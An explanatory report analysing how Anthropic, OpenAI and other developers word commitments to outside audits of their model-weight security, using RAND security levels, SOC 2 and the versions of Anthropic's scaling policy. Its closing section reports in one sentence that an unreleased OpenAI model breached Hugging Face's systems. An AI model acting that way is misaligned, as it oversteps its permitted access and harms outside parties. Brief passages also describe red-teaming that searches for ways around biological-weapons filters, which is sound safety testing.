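# Independent external validation of frontier AI developers' security commitments: how policies word it and whether it should be required

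## Security commitments and the kinds of outside check

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish promises about how they will protect those models from theft and tampering. External validation means that someone outside the company checks whether it has kept such a promise. Some developers' policies require an outside review, some mention it as an expectation, and many do not mention it.

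In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 and announced a stricter set of protections for it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers these protections should stop, including criminal hacker groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees who have no access to the systems that process the model. It excludes states that target the company specifically and insiders who do have that access. Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls and said 5.2% of its staff worked in security or closely related roles. A customer or regulator cannot tell from this information whether the protections would stop a competent criminal gang. The controls are inside Anthropic's own systems, and outsiders can examine most of them only with Anthropic's permission.

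### Frameworks, weights and thresholds

Anthropic made its promise under a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Companies began to publish these policies in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey that the research organisation METR updated in December 2025. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four joined later. At the time of its update, METR counted twelve published policies, and all but the Korean company Naver's contained measures to secure model weights.

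A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they hold its abilities. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* that they deserve protection first, because a thief who copies them gets the result of all the spending on training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A stolen copy also runs without the developer's external safeguards, such as the separate programs Anthropic uses to filter what goes into and comes out of its models.

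The size of weights also helps defenders. Weights run to terabytes, so a company can limit how fast data leaves its systems and make a theft slow enough to notice. Anthropic had a preliminary version of this control in place in May 2025. Research ideas are harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a short conversation can give some of them away.

Most frameworks tie the strength of security to what a model can do. The developer defines a capability threshold, tests each new model against it, and applies stronger protections to any model that crosses it. The threshold in the Opus 4 case was the ability to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule that out, so it applied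 the stricter standard as a precaution. The stronger protections are therefore meant to start when theft of the model would begin to matter most, and the developer itself judges when that is.

### The RAND security levels

A claim that a system is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND defined five cumulative security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker, and listed the measures it would expect at each level, including tests of the defences.

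| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Testing that RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Internal review at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Review and penetration test by an accredited third party; bug bounty |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Continuous penetration testing; elite external red team |
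| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | Testers with experience of intelligence agencies; trial attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | Active search for vulnerabilities that nobody has yet reported |

RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for that level, has since appeared in a first version and uses the terms of RAND's scale.

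RAND stressed that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims to be at SL3 has no RAND certificate to support the claim. An outside reviewer can still compare the company's controls with the list, but the result will be more reliable for the lower levels, because the experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on the higher levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

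Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" and RAND's SL3 both list criminals and corporate spies, but RAND's level also covers insider threats generally, while Anthropic excluded employees who can reach the systems that process the weights. A reviewer who confirmed that Anthropic met its own standard would therefore not have confirmed that it met SL3.

### Whether a control exists and whether it works

A review of a security control's design can leave open whether staff follow it. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. A reviewer can study this rule and conclude that a thief with one stolen account would probably fail to reach the weights, which is a finding about design. Whether staff followed the rule every time over six months is a question of operating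 effectiveness, and answering it takes access logs and a sample of real requests. The difference matters in practice because in May 2025 Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work.

SOC 2, a common form of security report for companies that provide services to others, has two types that reflect this distinction. AccountingTools' *The difference between SOC Type 1 and Type 2 reports* explains that in a Type 1 report, an outside auditor gives an opinion on management's description of its system and on the design of the controls. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on how the controls operated over a stated period. It also describes the auditor's tests and their results, according to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), which Mimi Blanco-Best of the AICPA, the US accountants' professional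 body, attached to a written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans.

Anthropic holds a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which is evidence that an outside auditor tested its controls in use. Its value as evidence of protection against weight theft depends on its scope. A SOC 2 examination generally covers the systems that deliver a service to customers, which may not include the machines used to train the next model. The auditor assesses the controls against the company's own service commitments, under general criteria such as security and confidentiality. The auditor would therefore consider a promise to withstand organised cybercrime only if the company had included it in those commitments.

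According to the accounting firm KPMG, a SOC 2 report also highlights deviations from the way controls should work, so having a report does not mean that every control worked properly. The public usually cannot tell whether a report lists deviations, because it goes only to parties who know the system well, such as customers, business partners and regulators. Blanco-Best's comparison includes a related examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, which usually covers an organisation's whole security programme and produces a report suitable for general readers.

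### General standards and the company's own promise

ISO 27001 certification, which Anthropic also holds, is less relevant to whether model weights could be stolen. The standard covers an organisation's information security management system, which is how it finds security risks, decides what to do about them and keeps the process going. DQS, which issues such certificates, describes it in *ISO 27001 explained* as covering people, processes and technology "rather than any single technical control". ANAB, the US accreditation board, notes in *ISO/IEC 27001* that the organisation's own needs and objectives shape the system. Auditors return every year of a three-year cycle, according to NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, so the certificate is evidence of sustained attention to security, though not that a particular defence would stop a particular attacker.

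A tailored security audit can come closer. The auditor compares the company's actual controls, one by one, with a stated set of requirements, which may be the company's own framework or RAND's list for a given level. How much the audit reveals depends on its terms. NIST (2024), the US standards institute, published procedures for assessing the security requirements that RAND includes at SL3, and it lets the parties adapt the procedures and choose their depth and coverage. An audit can therefore involve a week of reading documents or months of testing.

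In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give auditors of AI companies two jobs: to verify the company's claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. A company may meet a general standard while breaking a specific promise in its framework, or keep a promise that is too weak to meet the standard. A procedural compliance review cannot detect a weak promise, because it checks only whether the company followed the steps in its own policy.

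In the same paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which rise as the auditor relies less on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The researchers add that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the system, so auditors should state the conditions under which a finding stays valid.

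### Attacking the system, and reading the plan

In other checks, testers try to break in instead of working from a list of requirements. In a penetration test, specialists look for weaknesses they can exploit in a system. Security red-teaming goes further and simulates a particular kind of attacker pursuing a particular asset. For SL3, RAND describes an outside team that gets substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee credentials so that it can act as an insider. RAND also wants testers to attack each independent layer of defence separately, and it counts the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole.

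If the testers reach the weights, they have proved that a weakness exists, but if they fail, they have shown only that one team did not find a way in with the time and access it had. A test by a team with the skills of a criminal gang is also weak evidence of whether an intelligence agency could get in, which is why RAND asks for different experience at SL4.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws, so many more people can join the search. It suits the parts of a system that outsiders can reach. It is a poor way to learn whether a spy could bribe an engineer or get hired as one, both of which are on RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights. If a bounty programme receives few reports, the defences may be strong, or the rewards may be too small to attract skilled hackers.

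"Red-teaming" and "bug bounty" have a second meaning in AI, where they often refer to attempts to make a model give harmful answers. Anthropic's 2025 document uses the terms in both senses. The bug bounty Anthropic ran with the company HackerOne before the launch of Opus 4 tested for harmful answers and did not test protections against the theft of weights.

A reviewer can also examine only documents, such as the threat model, which is the company's account of who might attack and how. Anthropic wrote its own and then consulted outside partners on whether it had covered everything. Such a review can catch an omission before the company builds the wrong defences. Anthropic named six primary routes of attack, and a reviewer comparing them with RAND's list might ask where distillation (training a copycat model on another model's answers) belongs. But even if the threat model is complete, reviewing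 it does not show whether the defences are in place or work.

### Independent and external

Policies often promise "independent" validation, but this does not necessarily mean validation by outsiders. The US government's catalogue of security controls, in the entry *CA-2 Control Assessments*, defines independent assessors as people who are free of conflicts of interest and do not assess their own work. It allows an organisation to use its own staff or hire assessors from outside. Under that definition, a separate team inside the company can carry out independent validation without showing the result to any outsider.

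Outside reviewers can lack independence. A company that picks its reviewer, pays the fee and decides what becomes public has considerable influence over the verdict. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to be barred from shopping for a friendly auditor, and people who move between the two sides to wait out a cooling-off period. They think auditors would still be needed if companies published more, because many security details should stay confidential and take an expert to interpret. Someone therefore has to check on the public's behalf, and the dispute is over who should decide that this check takes place.

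Some argue that developers should make outside review of their security mandatory in their own frameworks. Opponents would let each developer decide whether to have a review, because it knows its systems best and takes a risk each time it shows its defences to outsiders. Others want legislators to require outside review, so that a company cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

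## How Anthropic's policy has worded outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used both firm and soft wording for outside security review. One clause called external reviews "mandatory". Another, which applied to more dangerous models, described independent checks that Anthropic "expected" to take place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and neither clause is still in force. The current text, version 3.4, requires outsiders to review the company's written risk assessments in some circumstances and its compliance with its own procedures about once a year.

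### Two clauses from May 2025

Version 2.2 sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All of Anthropic's models had to meet ASL-2, whose security standard required a system that would probably stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4.

The ASL-2 Security Standard is a list of six short items in an appendix. The item on operations states that "mandatory external reviews should embed security within regular operations", alongside configuration management, compliance drills and "integrated security approaches". Anthropic gave no detail about any of these measures. The item on infrastructure also states that "external validation like SOC 2 compliance" must ensure that the company's defences keep pace with developments in security.

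For ASL-3, Anthropic had to satisfy four criteria, one of which concerned audits. It had to "develop plans" to audit the design and implementation of its security programme, and to share the findings with management. It then listed what it expected this to include:

- independent validation of its threat modelling and of the results of its risk assessment;
- an audit, based on samples, of whether the controls worked in practice;
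- periodic, broad and independent tests by expert red-teamers with a reputation in the industry and recognition in competitions.

The table puts seven questions to each clause.

| Question | ASL-2: "mandatory external reviews" | ASL-3: "we expect this to include" |
|---|---|---|
| How binding is the verb? | The reviews are "mandatory", but the verb is "should" | "Develop plans" to audit; the details are an expectation |
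| Who reviews? | Someone external, with no stated qualifications | "Independent" validators and red-teamers, possibly employees; anyone for the sampling audit |
| What do they examine? | No answer | Threat model, risk assessment, controls in use, resistance to attack |
| Against which standard? | No answer; SOC 2 is an example in the neighbouring item | Anthropic's own "defined controls" |
| How often? | No answer | "Periodic" red-teaming; findings on an "appropriate cadence" |
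| Who sees the result? | No answer | Management |
| What follows a failure? | No answer | Nothing specific to an audit; limits on deployment and training if the whole standard is unmet |

### What "mandatory" and "expect" committed Anthropic to

The ASL-2 clause is firmer than the words "should embed" suggest. Those words describe the purpose of the reviews, and the sentence presupposes that the reviews happen. The obligation comes from the body of the policy, where Anthropic wrote that all its models "must meet" the ASL-2 standards. If a year had passed with no external review, Anthropic would have struggled to claim that it had followed its policy.

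However, almost any external review would have fulfilled this promise, including a consultant's short visit and, arguably, a SOC 2 examination of limited scope. An outsider could therefore have found out whether Anthropic kept the promise, but would have learned little about its security by doing so.

The ASL-3 clause had the opposite weakness. Read literally, it required only plans for audits, which Anthropic could have made without carrying them out. A more generous reading is that the audits had to take place, because management was to receive their findings. Even on that reading, the clause said only that Anthropic expected the audits to include validation, sampling and red-teaming, so Anthropic could have left one out and said that its expectations had changed.

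Anthropic's use of "expect" elsewhere in the same standard supports this weaker interpretation. It wrote that it expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work in security or related roles, which reads as an estimate. (It reported 5.2% later that month.) The other half of ASL-3, which covers misuse of a deployed model, used stronger wording. It required Anthropic to "conduct red-teaming" that demonstrated that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Anthropic did not ask the red-teamers testing its security to demonstrate a comparable result.

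The ASL-3 clause also omits the word "external", so a separate team inside the company might have counted as independent. The description of the red-teamers suggests outside specialists, but employees can have the same credentials. For the sampling audit, Anthropic did not even ask for independence, so the staff who ran the controls could have checked their own work.

Anthropic had been more explicit in its plans for ASL-3, which it published in October 2024 and still lists on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). They include work with "a diverse range of external red team and penetration testing experts", who would simulate insider threats and attacks through the software supply chain. They also include an in-house team with similar expertise. The plans contain Anthropic's clearest statement that outsiders would attack its systems, but it labelled all these descriptions "non-binding".

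The strength of the ASL-3 clause is its detail. Anyone who followed it fully would examine whether the threat model was complete, whether staff followed the controls and whether a skilled attacker could get past them. A single external review under the ASL-2 clause might have answered none of these questions.

### Who would have learned of a failure

Under the ASL-3 clause, audit findings went to management, though other parts of version 2.2 could have led to wider disclosure of some of them. Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report explaining why it believed it met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough. If they chose to proceed, they shared the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic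 would publish a summary when it deployed the model, but no provision required the summary to include an auditor's conclusions.

If Anthropic could not show that it met ASL-3, it had to restrict deployment and further training. It could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were not possible, it would delete the weights. An unfavourable audit did not trigger these steps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could read a critical finding, conclude that the standard was still met and go ahead. They had to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

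Version 2.2 covered a failure to meet ASL-2 only through its general procedure for policy breaches. Staff could report a suspected breach anonymously, and Anthropic promised to investigate and take proportionate corrective action.

It is unclear whether the "mandatory" reviews still applied to a model once it moved up to ASL-3. Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 controls as enhancements of its existing ASL-2 controls, which suggests that the ASL-2 standard still applied, but it did not repeat the ASL-2 list in the ASL-3 criteria. If the standards were not cumulative, Anthropic's commitment to outside review was weaker for ASL-3 models, the ones most worth stealing.

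### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy.

| Version | Effective date | Changes that bear on outside review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with specific safeguards for ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | General criteria replace the specific ASL-3 safeguards; outside experts give input on assessments |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | None recorded |
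| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | None recorded |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; Risk Reports introduced |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New definition of the automated-research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request reviews and approves reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | None recorded |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Threshold revised again; several reviewers can divide a report between them |

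The move from version 1.0 to 2.0 helps explain why the two clauses differ so much. Anthropic said at the time that it was making the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". The ASL-3 audit clause fits that approach, since it gives the purpose of the audits and leaves the arrangements open. The ASL-2 standard in version 2.2 is still written as a list of controls.

Version 2.0 also added input from outside experts on capability and safeguards assessments, and by version 2.2 the policy committed Anthropic to "solicit input" from them. Asking for input commits the company to less than accepting a review does, because an expert can comment on a plan without seeing whether the company carried it out.

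Anthropic promised to log the differences between versions of its policy. The log lists no change to either audit clause after version 2.0, so the wording probably dates from October 2024 or earlier.

Anthropic dropped both clauses when it rewrote its policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It now uses the term ASL only for the protections on its existing models, and no longer defines future levels by lists of controls because it came to consider such lists too rigid. Version 3.4 does not require an external security review, independent validation of the threat model or an audit of the security controls.

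In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". Those controls therefore remain a minimum, although Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics. It does not mention audits among the protections it will maintain.

An outside audit could become an obligation indirectly. When Anthropic describes a measure in a Risk Report, it must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. If it reported that an outside firm tested its defences every year, it could stop the tests only if it disclosed the change, generally in a later report.

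In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said the new measures aimed to increase transparency and accountability. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and doubted that it would bind the company much, since Anthropic can change it at any time. That judgement is too sweeping for version 3.4, in which Anthropic wrote that it "will complete" an outside review in defined circumstances. But he is right that the company can easily amend this promise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them. The Trust is consulted but has no veto, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

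### When a Risk Report must go to an outside reviewer

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and what it has done to reduce those dangers. Version 3.4 of its policy includes an aspiration to "work toward a practice" of having outsiders review these reports and publish their comments. The policy makes review compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

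A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The company can reach that threshold in two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress could show a "dramatic acceleration", with Anthropic observing or expecting double the rate of progress that it would see without significant help from AI.

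Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be about 81-fold (nine times nine). The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over an extended period without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

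A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

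The two conditions have a reasonable purpose. Outside experts can criticise a report without special access if nearly all of it is public, and an error in a risk assessment matters less if the model is less dangerous. But a security gap could matter well before AI research is automated. A Risk Report on a model that might help people make biological weapons, the kind of danger behind ASL-3, could omit most of the security evidence, and the policy still wouldn't require an outside review.

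A summary table earlier in version 3.4 words the duty more broadly. Among Anthropic's plans for the automated-research threshold, it lists Risk Reports "subject to external review" by at least one credible and disinterested party, with no mention of redactions. According to a footnote, however, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule applies.

Since version 3.2, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, which Anthropic must then carry out even if neither condition is met. Because the Trust could request a review of the security section alone, this is the most direct way under the current policy to obtain outside scrutiny of security. The review can be private, however, so the public might never learn its findings.

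Changes to the definition of the threshold also affect when review becomes compulsory. In version 3.0, Anthropic's test was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The July 2026 revision excludes cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant or slows, so such cases would not require an outside review. Anthropic explained the exclusion by saying that other factors might keep offsetting the acceleration.

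### Whether the condition has been met

The definition began to matter in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic amended its share prospectus on 10 November to state that it had met the automated-research threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

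The policy does not make clear what this means for outside review. The pace of research across several models can meet the threshold, but review becomes compulsory only when a report covers a model that crosses it. Anthropic could argue that no such model exists yet. A critic could reply that the company defines highly capable models by this same threshold and has now declared it met. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". If it keeps to its schedule, it will publish its next Risk Report by February 2027 and will have to take a position there on which models count.

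Anthropic had already accepted one outside review that these conditions did not require, since it had not designated any model as crossing the threshold at the time. It gave METR a private version of its August 2026 report and other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risks of automated research, not how well Anthropic protects its weights. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. This shows that a reviewer with access can question the judgement that determines whether review is compulsory.

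Version 3.4 was still current at that point. Zinner found on 12 November that the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report. A further version may follow. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

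### Who may review, and what they see

Version 3.4 sets three criteria for reviewers. First, they must have significant experience evaluating AI models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and Anthropic considers it particularly important that they know how such evaluations can mislead. Second, they must have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Third, they must be free of conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the reviewers and their superiors must not have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

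Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewer and needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. This limits its ability to pick a sympathetic reviewer, although Anthropic still proposes the candidates.

None of the criteria mentions security expertise. A team that excels at finding dangerous abilities in a model may have no experience of breaking into a company network, and a specialist in network intrusion would appear to fail the requirement for experience in model evaluation. Anthropic can divide a report between reviewers according to their subject knowledge, so it could pair evaluation experts with people who also know security, but it is not required to.

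Reviewers would still read about security. Risk Reports must describe Anthropic's security measures and discuss their effectiveness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a heading on the security of model weights. Anthropic must give each section to at least one reviewer and may redact text only where the law prohibits disclosure or where it needs the redaction to maintain its legal rights, so it cannot withhold a passage from reviewers merely because the passage is sensitive.

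The reviewer then judges the argument in the report, including whether it has enough information, sound reasoning and justified redactions, and can recommend further ways to reduce risk. Anthropic expects to spend some time on follow-up questions, but it does not promise access to logs, interviews with engineers or permission to attack its systems. A reviewer could ask how Anthropic knew that staff followed its access rules, but the policy gives the reviewer no right to check a sample of requests. The ASL-3 clause of 2025 was softly worded, but it did describe that kind of test.

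The review can also come after the decision it concerns. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report by then. Anthropic would like outside reviews to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

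Reviewers must not disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, size and cost. They may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. This improves on version 2.2, which gave no one outside Anthropic a stated right to publish the findings of a security audit.

### The yearly procedural review

Anthropic kept one outside check from version 2.2 almost unchanged. It will commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The clause makes a firm commitment, specifies an external reviewer and gives an interval, so it is clearer on these points than either of the old audit clauses.

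In both versions of its policy, Anthropic limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its Risk Report on time, obtained the Trust's approval for an outside reviewer and shared the unredacted text with enough employees.

An internal review of the policy's first year shows what such checks can find. Anthropic reported on its policy page that it had completed one round of model evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other evaluations. These findings help in judging a company's discipline, but they concern its evaluations and have little bearing on the strength of its defences.

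Removing the old clauses also left a procedural reviewer with less to check. Under version 2.2, the reviewer could have checked whether Anthropic had held its mandatory external reviews or drawn up its audit plans. Version 3.4 no longer requires either step. It also does not require Anthropic to publish the procedural reviewer's findings, and it sets no criteria for that reviewer's expertise or independence, though it does for reviewers of Risk Reports.

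### Outside checks in the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic has moved its specific plans for security into a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the current policy requires it to maintain. The Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse and public policy, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. Under version 3.4 these goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic can change them, though it promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to meet it. A goal of having outsiders test its security would therefore be easier to drop than the "mandatory" reviews of 2025 were.

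The goals that Anthropic has reported completing mostly concern work inside the company. By April 2026 it had launched several research projects on unusual ways to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers, and had finished an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also lists a goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" as completed in October. For this goal, Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around its filters for biological weapons questions, and compared the results with those of outside participants in its bug bounties, which also tested protections against misuse rather than theft.

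## What other developers have promised

Among the other developers, OpenAI made the firmest promise of outside security review. It wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it will require regular third-party security audits for models above a certain level of danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is worded more loosely. Microsoft requires simulated attacks on the security of its more dangerous models, but decides for itself whether outsiders carry them out. Google DeepMind, Meta, Cohere, G42 and Magic describe security measures or targets, but the passages METR quotes from their frameworks name no outside auditor.

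The table applies the seven questions used for Anthropic's clauses. For companies other than OpenAI, it covers the security and accountability passages in METR's December 2025 comparison (only the accountability passages for Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI). A dash means the answer isn't in these passages. Some companies may have revised their frameworks since that comparison.

| Framework | How binding? | Who reviews? | What do they examine? | Against which standard? | How often? | Who sees the result? | What follows a failure? |
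|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Requires audits for High models | Third-party auditors | Security controls and practices | "Relevant standards" and identified threats | "Regularly" | Staff and leadership; public summary | Nothing specific to an audit |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Describes current practice | Internal and external assessors | Security controls | SOC 2 and ISO 27001, among others | Not stated | Not stated | Remediation plan for breaches of the EU code |
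| Microsoft | Requires red-teaming for high-risk models | Third parties "where appropriate" | Protection of weights against theft | Simulated attacks by relevant groups | – | – | – |
| Cohere | Lists tests among its controls | Bug bounty hunters; unspecified penetration testers | Products | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends security levels; no outside check | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | Limits access to models; no outside check of security | – | – | – | – | – | – |
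| G42 | Sets security levels; no outside check | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Magic | Promises security measures; no outside check | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon, NVIDIA, xAI | Internal oversight only | – | – | – | – | – | – |

### OpenAI's audit clause

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly adds to existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new way with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches High in any area, OpenAI requires the security practices listed in an appendix, which include "Independent Security Audits".

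OpenAI wants outside auditors to check regularly whether its security measures meet "relevant standards" and would hold up against the threats it has identified. The reference to threats makes this stronger than a promise of certification alone. However, OpenAI identifies the threats itself, and its framework does not name the attackers that its High security controls should stop. Auditors therefore have no published target comparable to RAND's SL3. The clause also sets no interval, so an audit every three years could count as regular.

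OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about how binding the list is. OpenAI titled the appendix "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments" and warned readers not to treat its examples as a definitive list for any given launch. It could cite that warning if it skipped an audit. But the security section begins with "We will require the following practices", and the main text cites that section as the standard that High models must meet. The warning better fits the rest of the appendix, which gives tables of possible measures against misuse and against models that act on their own, so the audit clause is best read as a firm duty.

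OpenAI also promised to publish a summary of its audits' security findings, the repairs and the key metrics. Neither of Anthropic's 2025 clauses offered outsiders that much. But OpenAI writes the summary itself, and a paragraph reporting that auditors found no serious problems might satisfy the promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 text, makes a similar complaint and calls for transparent external audits or, failing that, published penetration test results or a statement that competent red-teamers had tried a particular attack and failed. The public would learn from such a statement which attack the defences had withstood, but OpenAI's summary need not include this.

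The same list calls for penetration testing and for red-teaming of OpenAI's corporate, research and product systems, but doesn't mention outsiders for either. It also encourages bug bounties, which do involve outsiders. OpenAI could therefore have its own employees do all the penetration testing and red-teaming, and give the outside auditor only documents and logs to examine.

### Who acts on a bad audit

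An audit that found fault with OpenAI's security would not by itself stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms, judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. A board committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI requires High models to have appropriate security controls during development, so a bad audit would be evidence that it had broken its own rule, but the framework gives the auditor no way to enforce that rule.

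OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. This exception could arguably extend to audits, since OpenAI elsewhere counts security controls among its safeguards.

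### Softer wording for outside tests of models

OpenAI's clauses on outside evaluation of its models are weaker than its audit clause. If the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing of dangerous abilities, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". It will have outsiders stress-test its safeguards against misuse if it sees a need and can find high-quality testers. Its Safety Advisory Group may also choose to ask for independent expert opinions.

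The difference may reflect the supply of reviewers, since many firms audit corporate security but few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. That shortage would explain why the test is conditional on availability, but not why OpenAI alone decides whether a release warrants it.

OpenAI's earlier framework contained a firmer promise that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit the scorecards on which the company recorded its evaluation results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claims that OpenAI ignored this commitment and calls the 2025 wording "weaker but more honest". The charge comes from one commentator and concerns evaluations, not security. If the charge is accurate, it is a reason not to treat a firm promise as evidence that the company keeps it.

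### Critical models and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's 2025 framework has no security standard for Critical models. Instead, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached that level until the company had specified one. The gap became important on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI later gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released the model to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November.

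A model dangerous enough to be Critical would normally also pass the High threshold, so the audit duty should still apply to it. But the list of practices was written for High models. A more capable model is more attractive to the best-resourced attackers, yet the 2025 text does not require a tougher audit for it.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 18 November. Its September announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 framework.

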